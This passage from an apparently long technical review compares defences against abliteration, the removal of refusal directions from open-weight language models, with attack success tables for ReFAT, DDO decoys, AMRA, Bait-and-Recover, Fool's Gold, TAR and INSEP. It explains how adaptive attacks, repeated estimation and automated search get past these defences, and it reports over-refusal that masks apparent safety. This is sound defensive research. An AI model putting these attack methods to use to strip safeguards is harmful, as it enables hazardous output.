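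Brugere and colleagues included a control close to plain refusal training when they tested the parts of their method. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with randomly chosen training prompts and without the loss term that makes harmful and harmless prompts less separable. The remaining training used refusals, harmless answers, and refusals that follow a compliant opening.

| Harm score after the attack | Untouched | Near-plain control | Full defence |
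|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference-in-means attack | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| The same direction, removed with an offset | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Several local directions | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Average of all five attacks | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

On average, the near-plain control reduced harm a little over half as much as the full defence did. It matched the full defence against one attack and did worse than no defence against another, so the conclusion from a single-attack test would have depended heavily on which attack was used.

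In the same experiments, removing the term that preserves harmless answers gave an average harm score of 0.03, better than the full defence, but only 59% of that model's replies were coherent.

### A grid of controls on one small model

Merchan and colleagues designed their experiment around controls. They tested whether representation matching, which penalises differences between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, makes refusal harder to remove. Mean matching brings the average activations for the two groups of prompts closer together, which shrinks the difference that abliteration uses to find the refusal direction. Covariance matching makes the two groups more alike in how their activations vary around their averages.

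The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 566 harmful and 566 harmless prompts. Every copy trained on the original model's replies, which refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. The supervised-only copy had no other training, so it serves as simple refusal hardening. Other copies added mean matching, covariance matching, distillation, or combinations of these. Distillation trains a copy to keep the original model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. The researchers also trained two ReFAT models.

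They used separate development prompts to choose mean matching with distillation as the version to test most fully. Its exact control is the distillation-only copy, which differs only in lacking mean matching.

The attack removed one direction, estimated a new one on the altered model, removed that too, and continued to an attack rank of 20. The main version considered only directions from the first 80% of the layers, a rule taken from the code of Arditi and colleagues. At each rank, the researchers measured refusals on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used for training.

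#### The Wilson interval

A refusal rate from 500 prompts is an estimate, and another 500 would give a slightly different one. Merchan and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval. If the model refuses a share p of n prompts, the 95% interval contains every true rate q for which

|p − q| ≤ 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n).

The square root is the typical sampling error if the true rate were q. Solving for q gives the two ends of the interval:

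[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

At rank 4, the untouched model refused 109 of 500 harmful prompts, or 21.8%. The Wilson formula gives (0.2218 ± 0.0364)/1.0077, an interval from 18.4 to 25.6%. It still gives a nonzero error when a model refuses every prompt, whereas a simpler method that calculates the sampling error from p alone gives zero. ReFAT refused all 500 prompts before the attack, and its Wilson interval runs from 99.2 to 100%.

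The researchers compare models by the first rank at which the whole interval for the refusal rate on harmful prompts lies below 30%. With 500 prompts, this means 129 refusals or fewer. The 30% threshold is a convention based on how a rank-1 attack affected the original model, and has no special meaning for safety.

#### Results of the main attack

The table below also gives a selectivity score, the average gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts over ranks 0 to 20. A score of 1 would mean the model refused every harmful prompt and no harmless one throughout the attack.

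| Training | Harmful refused before attack (%) | Harmless refused before attack (%) | Rank at which refusal falls below 30% | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 98.2 | 7.8 | 4 | 0.164 |
| Supervised only | 98.6 | 6.2 | 5 | 0.220 |
| Distillation only | 97.8 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.180 |
| Mean matching with distillation (selected) | 95.2 | 3.6 | 11 | 0.247 |
| Mean matching | 92.6 | 13.8 | not by 20 | 0.387 |
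| Covariance matching | 99.8 | 16.6 | 17 | 0.378 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 93.0 | 52.8 | 11 | 0.331 |
| ReFAT, one pass through the data | 100.0 | 23.8 | 9 | 0.311 |
| ReFAT, three passes | 100.0 | 21.2 | 12 | 0.437 |

By attack rank, the plain control is barely better than no defence. This is unsurprising, since it had little to learn from training on refusals the original model already gave. Distillation alone did no better than the control, which suggests that mean matching caused the rise in attack rank from 5 to 11.

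The selected defence has a smaller advantage over the supervised-only copy on selectivity than on rank. The supervised-only copy raised selectivity from 0.164 to 0.220, about two-thirds of the way to the selected defence's 0.247. Both measures come from the same attack and replies, but the rank depends on when one curve crosses a threshold, while selectivity averages over the whole attack and subtracts refusals of harmless prompts.

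### Over-refusal before and after the attack

Attack rank counts only harmful prompts, so a model can score well by refusing too much. The copy with both kinds of matching and no distillation reached rank 11, the same as the selected defence, but it refused more than half of harmless prompts before any attack. If a model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts, some of its refusals probably don't depend on the difference between them and may survive abliteration.

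Distillation prevented most of this over-refusal. Adding it to mean matching lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 13.8% to 3.6%, but the attack then needed only 11 directions, whereas 20 had not been enough without distillation. Over-refusal is unlikely to explain all of that change, because selectivity subtracts refusals of harmless prompts and mean matching without distillation still has one of the highest selectivity scores in the table.

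The selected defence appears to work well before the attack, but further tests showed over-refusal that appeared only afterwards. The main test used only harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. Merchan and colleagues also tested prompts that had not been filtered this way, reusing the directions they had already found.

| Unfiltered prompts | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Gap (points) |
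|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, before attack | 90.0 | 13.2 | 76.8 |
| Untouched, rank 4 | 12.2 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Selected defence, before attack | 88.4 | 5.8 | 82.6 |
| Selected defence, rank 4 | 38.2 | 23.4 | 14.8 |

At rank 4, the defended model refused 26 points more of the harmful prompts than the untouched one. But it also refused many more harmless prompts, so the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was only 4.8 points wider than the untouched model's. On further prompts from three public benchmarks, the defended model refused 31.2% of harmful prompts and 26.6% of harmless ones at the same rank, so whether a prompt was harmful had little effect on whether the model refused it.

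### How the advantage disappears

#### When the attacker may use every layer

The main attack excluded the last fifth of the layers. When Merchan and colleagues made every layer available to it, the selected defence fell below the line at rank 3, while the untouched model did not fall below it within 20 directions.

| Layers the attack may use | Untouched | Selected defence |
|---|---|---|
| First 80% | 4 | 11 |
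| All | not by 20 | 3 |
| Whichever works better | 4 | 3 |

An attacker can run both versions and keep the better result, as in the last row. By that measure, the defence is slightly worse than having no defence.

The wider attack on the defended model took its second and third directions from layers 14 and 15, which the narrower attack could not use. Mean matching may therefore have moved the refusal signal to later layers without making it harder to remove.

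Surprisingly, the untouched model resisted the wider search better. The attack picks the direction that looks best at each step and never revisits its choice, so more options can lead it to a worse sequence. The untouched model's observed refusal rate fell below 30% at rank 2, but the upper end of the interval stayed above 30%, so "not by 20" is a much weaker result than it sounds.

#### When the attack fits the model

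The researchers also used numerical optimisation to fit a separate attack to each of three models at each of four ranks. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Attack rank | Untouched | Selected defence | ReFAT, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 22.2 | 53.0 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| 16 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 75.8 |

The selected defence did better than the untouched model at rank 1 but worse at rank 4, where its interval was entirely below 30% and the untouched model's was not. An attacker can choose the rank, so the lowest figure in each column matters most. The lowest figures are 16.0% for the untouched model and 17.6% for the defended one, a negligible difference.

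ReFAT held up better, with a minimum of 40.8%, but it also refused 18 to 26% of harmless prompts during these attacks. Merchan and colleagues did not run the fitted attack on the supervised-only or distillation-only copies, so it is unclear how much of ReFAT's resistance plain refusal training would have matched.

#### On another model

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the selected defence fell below 30% at rank 1, while the untouched model lasted until rank 2. The supervised-only copy also fell at rank 1, and its selectivity was 0.056, compared with 0.241 for the untouched model and 0.020 for the selected defence. Fine-tuning Qwen on its own replies was therefore enough to make its refusals much easier to remove, even without mean matching. ReFAT lasted until rank 4, but it refused 38.2% of harmless prompts before the attack.

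### A smaller test in which the plain control looks strong

The ReFAT models differed from the other copies in more than one respect, so Merchan and colleagues ran a smaller and more closely matched experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. They trained one copy with distillation, one with ReFAT's removal of refusal directions during training, one with both, and one with neither. All four trained on the same 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts for eight updates. The attack removed one direction, estimated separately for each copy.

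| Training | Harmful / harmless refused before attack (%) | Harmful / harmless refused at rank 1 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 100.0 / 15.6 | 98.0 / 20.2 | 45.9 |
| With distillation | 98.0 / 18.2 | 50.0 / 7.6 | 46.3 |
| With ReFAT's removal | 100.0 / 27.2 | 87.8 / 20.4 | 45.4 |
| With both | 97.0 / 1.6 | 77.6 / 0.6 | 42.2 |

The plain control did best on harmful prompts. It still refused 98.0% of them, ten points more than the copy with ReFAT's removal, but it also refused 20.2% of harmless prompts. The gap between its two refusal rates was 77.8 points, almost the same as the 77.0 points for the copy with both ingredients. A user would still find those two models very different, because the copy with both ingredients refused only 0.6% of harmless prompts.

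Testing every combination also showed an interaction, meaning the effect of one ingredient depended on the other. Before the attack, distillation raised harmless refusals by 2.6 points alone, but lowered them by 25.6 points when combined with ReFAT's removal. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −25.6 − 2.6 = −28.2 points. The same calculation for MMLU gives −3.59 points, so the combination that solved over-refusal also reduced general knowledge somewhat. None of the four copies met all the standards the researchers had set for refusal and ability.

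The size of the drop in GSM8K accuracy depends on the scoring. When the scorer took the last number in the reply as the answer, the copy with both ingredients scored 41.2% and the untouched model scored 43.8%. When the scorer required a particular answer format, they scored 16.2% and 32.6%. Much of the drop under the strict rule came from a change in how the model presented its answers.

### Why the plain control's results vary

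The supervised-only copies of Llama-3.2-1B look weak in the large experiment and strong in the small one. The copy in the large experiment was trained for 27 updates and the copy in the small one for eight. Before the attack, the small experiment's copy refused 15.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 6.2% for the other. Some of its strength after the attack may come from a greater overall tendency to refuse.

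The attacks also differed, since the small experiment stopped after removing one direction, while the large one continued until refusal had collapsed. If the search picked a poor direction for the plain copy, that copy would look robust at rank 1 even if removing a second direction would have disabled its refusals. The researchers estimated a separate direction for each copy, as a real attacker would, so each result depends on both the training and how good a direction the search found.

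Chance in training is another possible cause, because Merchan and colleagues trained each version only once. Their Wilson intervals show how much a refusal rate might change with different prompts, but not with another training run. They also give no interval for the ranks. A difference between ranks 4 and 5 could easily be noise, and even the difference between 5 and 11 needs repeated runs to confirm it.

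Some results seem more repeatable than others in other experiments. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removing each model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plainly worded harmful requests in all twelve models tested, which differed in base model and post-training seed, so the basic effect of abliteration doesn't depend on a single training run. The effects of defences can vary much more. Brugere and colleagues trained each variant of their method three times and combined safety, answer quality and knowledge into a score from 0 to 1. Their near-plain control scored 0.692 with a standard error of 0.020, but the variant without training on harmless answers scored 0.486 with a standard error of 0.232, so a single run of that variant could have made it look either good or useless as a defence.

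## Decoy defences and attackers who estimate the direction again

Abliteration works only as well as the direction the attacker finds. In Merchan and colleagues' tests, a poor choice of direction may have been enough to make a plain control look robust. Some defences try to cause such poor choices by distorting the attacker's estimate while leaving the refusal mechanism unchanged, so that the attacker removes a direction that has little to do with refusing.

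In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith create a decoy by rewriting a few neurons, or just one per layer in the simplest version. On harmful prompts, these neurons add the decoy, a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction, but they add little on harmless prompts. Both the decoy and the refusal signal therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the difference in means can't separate them, and the larger signal dominates the estimate.

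### How a decoy changes the estimate

In a two-dimensional example, refusal lies along the first axis and the decoy along the second. If the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along the first axis and by 10 along the second, the difference in means is (2, 10). Its length is √(4 + 100) = 10.2, so its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 2/10.2 = 0.20. Removing the difference-in-means direction from a refusal signal of (2, 0) leaves √(1 − 0.20²), or about 98%, of that signal's length.

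The 98% figure applies only to a refusal signal that arrives without the decoy. An activation of (2, 10) carries both signals in the average proportion and lies exactly along the estimated direction, so removing that direction leaves (0, 0), with no refusal signal. The defence therefore presumably works only if some of the refusal signal enters the residual stream without a matching decoy, for instance from later layers. This is compatible with Muhamed and colleagues' finding that, in models where refusal depends on a few layers, decoys should go before those layers. They also prove a bound on the overlap between the removed directions and the refusal directions, but a small overlap doesn't by itself guarantee that the model still refuses.

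The size of the decoy depends on the prompt. If a is the refusal component of a neuron's input, the neuron's output is proportional to

g(a) = βa²σ(βa),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the neuron responds. With β = 1, an input of 0.5 gives 0.16 and an input of 3 gives 8.6. The input is six times as large, but the output is about 55 times as large.

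A linear defence would be easier to get around. If it multiplies every activation by a matrix T, it also multiplies the difference in means by T, so an attacker who estimates the direction again finds the new one. Muhamed and colleagues tried three linear defences, including one that rotates the refusal direction, and attack success was between 68% and 92% once the attacker estimated the direction again.

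A random decoy does little either. With randomly chosen decoy directions, attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 72.3%, compared with 85.1% for the original model. The full method adjusts the directions by gradient descent while the model's other weights stay fixed. It has four aims:

- the model keeps refusing harmful requests;
- it answers harmless ones as before;
- its output stays the same when a simulated attack removes a newly estimated direction;
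- it prefers refusal words such as "Sorry" to words such as "Sure" at the start of a refusal.

With all four aims, attack success was 1.8%. It rose to 43.2% without the simulated attack and to 41.8% without the preference for refusal words. Without that preference, a model could satisfy the other aims by agreeing first and changing course mid-sentence. DDO prepares a model for the standard attack much as ReFAT does, and the 1.8% was again measured against the attack used in preparation.

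### Three attackers, three results

Muhamed and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against three attackers. The standard attacker estimates a direction once at each layer and removes it. The second estimates the direction again after each removal, for up to eight rounds. The third runs an automated search over permanent weight edits, varying the direction and strength across layers, and keeps the best of 200 attempts. The first three columns of figures give attack success, and the last gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answers before any attack. All figures are percentages.

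| Defence | Standard attack | Automated search | Repeated estimation, worst round | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | – | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO, single decoy signal | 1.8 | 18.0 | – | 91.6 |
| DDO, eight decoy groups | – | – | 65 | – |

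RepBend is a trained defence that reshapes the model's activations. It had the best result against both stronger attackers, although it looked slightly worse than DDO and circuit breakers against the standard attack.

ReFAT held the standard attack to 4.4%, but did barely better than no defence against the automated search. A tester who ran only the standard attack would have rated ReFAT and RepBend equally.

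DDO's results come from two versions of the defence. The version with a single decoy signal produced the 1.8% and the 18%, both averaged over three judges. The version with eight groups of decoy neurons produced the 65%, which was scored by only one safety classifier. An earlier abstract of *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes 65% against 58% as matching the trained defences. The later paper calls the results comparable, which is fairer, but the defence still failed on nearly two-thirds of requests.

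Reply quality also fell under repeated estimation. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, the original model scored 7.89. After eight rounds, RepBend scored 6.17, circuit breakers 5.90, DDO 5.82 and ReFAT 4.01. ReFAT's score was even lower in the first round, at 2.46, so some of its apparent safety came from broken replies.

Using more decoys makes each one weaker if their total strength is fixed. When a total strength B is spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, each decoy has strength B/√k, so a total of 10 allows one decoy of strength 10 or four of strength 5. One strong decoy should mislead a rank-1 attack best, but an attacker who removes many directions might remove it and then reach refusal. The measurements fit this pattern, since going from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of a rank-1 attack from 10 to 27% and lowered that of a rank-16 attack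 from 5 to 2%. But another test of the single-signal version put rank-16 success at 39%, so it is hard to know how much the extra groups help.

Using more contrast prompts did not help the attacker. The attack's success rate stayed between 6 and 12% as the number of prompts of each kind rose from 32 to 1,024. This makes sense because averaging over more prompts reduces random error, but the decoy causes systematic error.

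The standard attack also succeeded less than 10% of the time on models from five other families. On Mistral-7B, its success rate fell from 86.3% to zero. But the two stronger attackers were tested mainly on Llama-3, and a low success rate for the standard attack was a poor predictor of how well a defence withstood the stronger ones.

### Aliases, bait and false answers

Truong's refusal aliases (AMRA) also interfere with the estimate. The method edits the parts of each layer that write to the residual stream so that they write small random vectors, the aliases, in place of the refusal signal. It then adjusts the parts of later layers that read the stream so that they respond roughly as before.

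Truong estimated the direction again on each defended model and reports a refusal score, which is higher when the model leans more towards refusing and isn't a percentage.

| Model | Version | Refusal score before attack | Refusal score after attack | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | original | 10.03 | 5.69 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
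| Gemma-2-9B | original | 7.12 | −16.01 | 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | aliases | 7.20 | −1.31 | 69.3 | 33.6 |

On Gemma, the aliases prevented most of the drop in the score, but it still ended below zero, and the model's accuracy in school mathematics fell by two-fifths. On Llama they did little harm, but the attack may have been weak, because it left even the original model with a clearly positive score. Xie and colleagues' attack, by contrast, disabled most of Llama-3-8B's refusals.

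The paper's figures for harmful output seem to describe the models before the attack, because they give the original Gemma an attack success rate of 2%, which is plausible only before abliteration. We therefore don't know how many harmful requests the defended models answered afterwards. Truong tested one attack and acknowledges that aliases make the refusal direction harder to locate without strengthening it.

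*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) uses one layer to distort the signal that the attacker measures and the next to repair it before the distortion can affect the reply. The researchers tested two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models against an automated search, and recorded the lowest refusal rate it could reach while keeping changes to the model's behaviour on harmless prompts within a set limit. The average rose from 16.25% without the defence to 71.75% with it, and MMLU accuracy barely changed. With a limit ten times as high, the averages were 3.75% without the defence and 54% with it. The researchers did not try other ways of estimating the direction or compare their method with earlier defences.

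Russinovich's Fool's Gold assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and trains the model to give confident but wrong answers once that happens. In seven of the eight models tested, 51 to 90% of the attacked model's answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that a judge model rated as fatal to the procedure. That share was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than in attacked models without the defence.

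However, an attacker who asked for 64 answers to each request could assemble a fully usable one for 2 of 24 prompts (8.3%) on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B. A wrong procedure may itself be dangerous, and Russinovich leaves open how to make the false answers fail safely.

### The record of defences under adaptive attack

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. DDO's threat model likewise assumes that the attacker knows the defence is present and can adapt to it.

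The history of machine-learning defences supports the assumption. In image recognition, researchers repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier), and others broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in text the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Against two of them, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

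Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

These studies probably overstate how often defences fail, since failed attempts to break a defence are less likely to be published. They also cover attacks that use prompts rather than edited weights. But someone who has the weights can do everything a prompt attacker can and more, so it would be surprising if weight-level defences were easier to get right.

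The nearest precedent involves safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presented it as the first method to withstand the rigorous tests considered in the paper. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated attacks from the original evaluations of TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise. They used the released models and original code, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

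TAR was meant to keep a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology near 25%, the level of guessing. Of the three attacks that were later rerun, the original paper reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR. Under two of the three training settings, the worst run against RepNoise left the model about as harmful as the undefended one.

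The originally reported numbers fell within the range of the new runs, but each was a single draw from a wide distribution. If an attack works 30% of the time, one trial will probably fail and make the defence look effective, but an attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The mean over 28 attacks in the TAR paper's main table is similarly misleading, because an attacker needs only one that works.

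Testers could no longer extract hidden knowledge from a later version of TAR by rewording their questions, but the fix also made it oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

Both safeguards were tested against the kind of attack they were built for. Kuo and colleagues instead tested TAR and SEAM (a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model) against abliteration and prefilling, which involve no training. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16 and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far less effort.

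### Hiding refusal or strengthening it

A decoy hides the refusal direction, while DeepRefusal tries to make the model refuse without it. A tester can tell whether a defence only hides the direction by taking the one the defender measured before applying the defence and removing it from the defended model. If refusal disappears, the mechanism is as fragile as before and only harder to find. DeepRefusal passed this test in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The developer of a decoy defence could run it too, but an outside attacker could not, because they never see the original model.

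Encryption can safely depend on a hidden key because guessing the key would take more computation than anyone can perform, and the owner can replace it if it leaks. Hiding a refusal direction gives much weaker protection, since anyone with the weights can estimate it in minutes and the developer can't change it after release.

The distinction is less clear in practice, since ReFAT and RepBend ended up within seven points of DDO under repeated estimation, although both train the model itself. Training may have strengthened refusal only against the directions that came up during training. Muhamed and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that RepBend did so well against the automated search because training had spread refusal over many parameters, whereas a small edit like DDO's is easier to isolate. Young mentions that strength could also take the form of self-repair, in which later layers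 compensate for a removed component. A model with more self-repair should keep more of its refusals after the same edit.

### When a failed attack is only a weak one

*Bait-and-Recover* shows how easily a poor search can mislead a tester. The search could use one direction for the whole network or a separate direction for each layer. With separate directions, the undefended Qwen3-8B still refused 99% of harmful prompts, which would make it look almost immune to abliteration, but with a single direction it refused only 11%. The defended model refused 88% with separate directions and 60% with a single direction. A tester who tried only separate directions would therefore have concluded that the defence made the model less safe.

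The attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM on HarmBench, varying how many combinations of layer and strength the attacker could try and again counting a prompt as a success if any attempt worked. One random combination succeeded on 5% of prompts, five on 22%, twenty on 56% and all 96 on 93%. Part of this rise comes from the lenient counting. But five combinations reached 90% when they were first selected using separate prompts, so a modest search would have revealed most of SEAM's weakness.

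Checking that the attack works on the undefended model is a sensible positive control. It would have exposed the failed search on Qwen3-8B. But it can't show that the attack suits the defended model, where refusal may depend on other layers or directions.

Russinovich adopts a stricter rule. Before testers assess a defence, the attack on each defended model must reduce refusals to 20% or less, leave the replies coherent and draw out content that is actually harmful. If it doesn't, the testers search harder and the defence gets no credit. The rule suits Fool's Gold, which is designed on the assumption that refusal will fail. It can't be applied in full to a defence meant to preserve refusal, because an attack that met the rule's conditions would show that the defence had failed. Testers of such a defence could still adopt part of the rule by fixing a search budget in advance and using all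 of it on the defended model, even when the first attempts fail.

### The case for raising the cost

Defenders can reply that most people who remove refusal are not experts, and either run a ready-made tool with its default settings or download a model that someone else has edited. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight checkpoints with modified safety behaviour, over half of them in a format suited to home computers. They present DDO as a layer that makes the easiest attacks harder, and do not promise that it will stop a determined attacker. Applying DDO takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences, so even a model-hosting website could do it.

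The automated search is the most relevant of the three tests for this purpose, because it stands in for a tool that needs no expertise. A fall from 88.7% to 18% would frustrate many casual users. RepBend's 1.3% would frustrate more of them, if the developer can afford the training.

Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard can be useful against a limited attacker, provided its developers specify exactly which attacker. They compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A refusal defence could carry a similar rating, such as the attacker's success rate after a stated number of attempts, with a stated list of what the attacker may vary.

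Nasr and colleagues are less sympathetic, arguing that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption does if it can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware. An informed attacker could probably break DDO with much less, since each new round of estimation mainly requires running the model on another set of prompts. The obstacle is knowing that another round is needed, and the developers of a popular tool could remove it by building in the extra rounds for everyone.

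Sharing further weakens the argument that a defence helps by making refusal more work to remove. Suppose a defence raises the time needed from ten minutes to ten hours, and 1,000 people want the edited model. The defence would add almost 10,000 hours of work in total if each person did the editing, but if one person does it and uploads the result, the work comes to 36 seconds per user. Making removal slower should therefore help most with obscure models that no skilled person bothers to edit, and with popular models before the first edited copy appears.

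The skill barrier may not last either. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that if a bad actor has an AI model that can do the engineering needed to get around a safeguard, tamper resistance depends largely on how much that work costs. A defence that relies on attackers being unable to adapt their tools would then lose much of its value, even if nobody found a better attack.

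## Seven defences compared under five attacks

Defences are hard to compare across papers because each research group used its own models, attacks and scoring. Before running a common test, Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier ones and found that most defences had faced only one abliteration attack. Of the seven abliteration attacks in the survey, only one had been tried on a defended model by its developers.

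The common test covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT, ART and AMRA target abliteration, while circuit breakers, LAT and Booster have broader aims. Booster trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect on it. The seventh defence, INSEP, is Brugere and colleagues' own.

Four of the attacks edit the weights. The standard one removes the difference-in-means direction, and a variant removes it with an offset based on harmless prompts. The third removes several local directions, and the fourth is an automated search that tries many edits and keeps the best. The fifth, prefilling, leaves the weights unchanged.

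The researchers trained each defence three times on each model. For the standard, offset and local-direction attacks, they drew three samples of contrast prompts for each trained copy, which gives nine results per attack. The automated search and prefilling attacks give three results each, so every defence has 3 × 9 + 2 × 3 = 33 harm scores on each model. The exception is AMRA, which has no scores on Phi-4 because it edits three weight matrices separately and Phi-4 merges them into one.

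### How INSEP works

INSEP trains the model to make its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference-in-means direction, which is meant to make the attacker's estimate useless. The training reduces d, the squared gap between the two groups' means along that direction divided by the sum of their variances. Shrinking all the activations equally doesn't reduce d, because halving them, for example, divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

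Reducing d is easy if the model may forget how to refuse, so the training loss has three further terms:

loss = 4 × d/d₀ + 4 × refusal + 2 × compliance + 2 × refusal after a compliant opening.

Here d₀ is the separability before training. By default, d comes from whichever layer currently separates the groups best, which is where an attacker would look. The refusal and compliance terms train the model to reproduce its own earlier refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. The researchers discard cases where the original model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one, so INSEP doesn't teach those mistakes. Training takes 150 steps and re-estimates the direction at each one.

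At every step, INSEP also picks out the prompts that are still easiest to separate and concentrates training on them. Suppose four harmful prompts lie at 1, 2, 8 and 9 along an axis, and four harmless ones at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The averages are 5 and 1.5 and the variances 12.5 and 1.25, so d = 3.5²/13.75 = 0.89. If INSEP chooses two prompts from each group, it takes the harmful ones at 8 and 9 and the harmless ones at 0 and 1, and d rises to 8²/0.5 = 128.

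The real method selects 64 of the 128 prompts in each group. There are about 10³⁷ ways to do this for a single group, but the best set always consists of 64 consecutive prompts along the axis. That leaves 65 candidate sets per group and 65² = 4,225 pairs to check.

This selection contributes little, however. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had an overall score of 0.878 (standard error 0.010), and random selection lowered it to 0.856 (standard error 0.013). Dropping the separability term from the loss lowered it much more, to 0.705.

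### Refusing without a wide gap between prompts

Abu Shairah and colleagues argued that their hardened models kept refusing because harmful and harmless prompts stayed far apart after the attack. INSEP instead brings the averages for the two kinds of prompt together before any attack. In Llama-3.2-1B, it cut the distance between them at one middle layer about tenfold (the squared distance fell from 5.06 to 0.05), and the model still refused after abliteration.

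Brugere and colleagues then looked for differences that the standard attack misses. They used a linear classifier that accounts for how the activations vary, and measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Llama-3.2-1B | AUC, difference in means | AUC, classifier's direction | Harm after removing the difference in means | Harm after removing the classifier's direction |
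|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.540 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | 0.488 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.036 |

In the INSEP model, a direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the difference in means doesn't find it. Removing that direction didn't help the attacker either. It already separated the prompts in the first layer of the untrained model, so it probably reflects their wording and topic more than refusal.

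A large distance between the averages is therefore unnecessary for resisting this attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues might still be right in a looser sense, since both kinds of model can presumably tell harmful requests from harmless ones after training. But the distance they measured can't be the general explanation. (They took it at the last layer of other models, so the two sets of measurements don't conflict directly.)

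Brugere and colleagues infer that INSEP's refusals now depend on some structure outside the estimated direction, but they don't identify it. They also don't report removing the *original* model's refusal direction from the INSEP model, a test that would help show whether training strengthened refusal or only hid it.

### A score that penalises broken models

A harm score alone would favour models that no longer work. Brugere and colleagues give an example from AMRA on OLMo-2-1B that a harm classifier counts as safe. When asked how to make a replica document for a prank, the model promised a document, wrote the heading "Document Number 001" and then started repeating it.

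They therefore also measure coherence, over-refusal and directness, which is the share of replies that try to answer the question. The composite score is

(1 − mean harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × retained MMLU,

where retained MMLU is the model's MMLU score divided by the original's, with a maximum of 1.

On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.046, 0.041, 0.064, 0.048 and 0.117, with a mean of 0.063. That is lower than INSEP's 0.075 and far below the undefended model's 0.504. But AMRA's coherence was 0.538, its directness 0.527 and its over-refusal 0.330, so the lowest of the three quality terms is 0.527. Its MMLU score fell from 0.782 to 0.663, which is 84.8% of the original. The composite is

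(1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.419.

The undefended model scores (1 − 0.504) × 0.949 × 1 = 0.470. By this measure, AMRA made the model worse overall, even though it had the lowest harm of any defence.

The formula takes the minimum of the three terms instead of multiplying them, so that one fault isn't counted several times. For example, a garbled reply is usually also indirect. Multiplying the terms would have reduced AMRA's quality factor to 0.19.

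The next table applies the formula to every defence on this model. The worst-case composite replaces the mean harm with the harm from the most successful attack.

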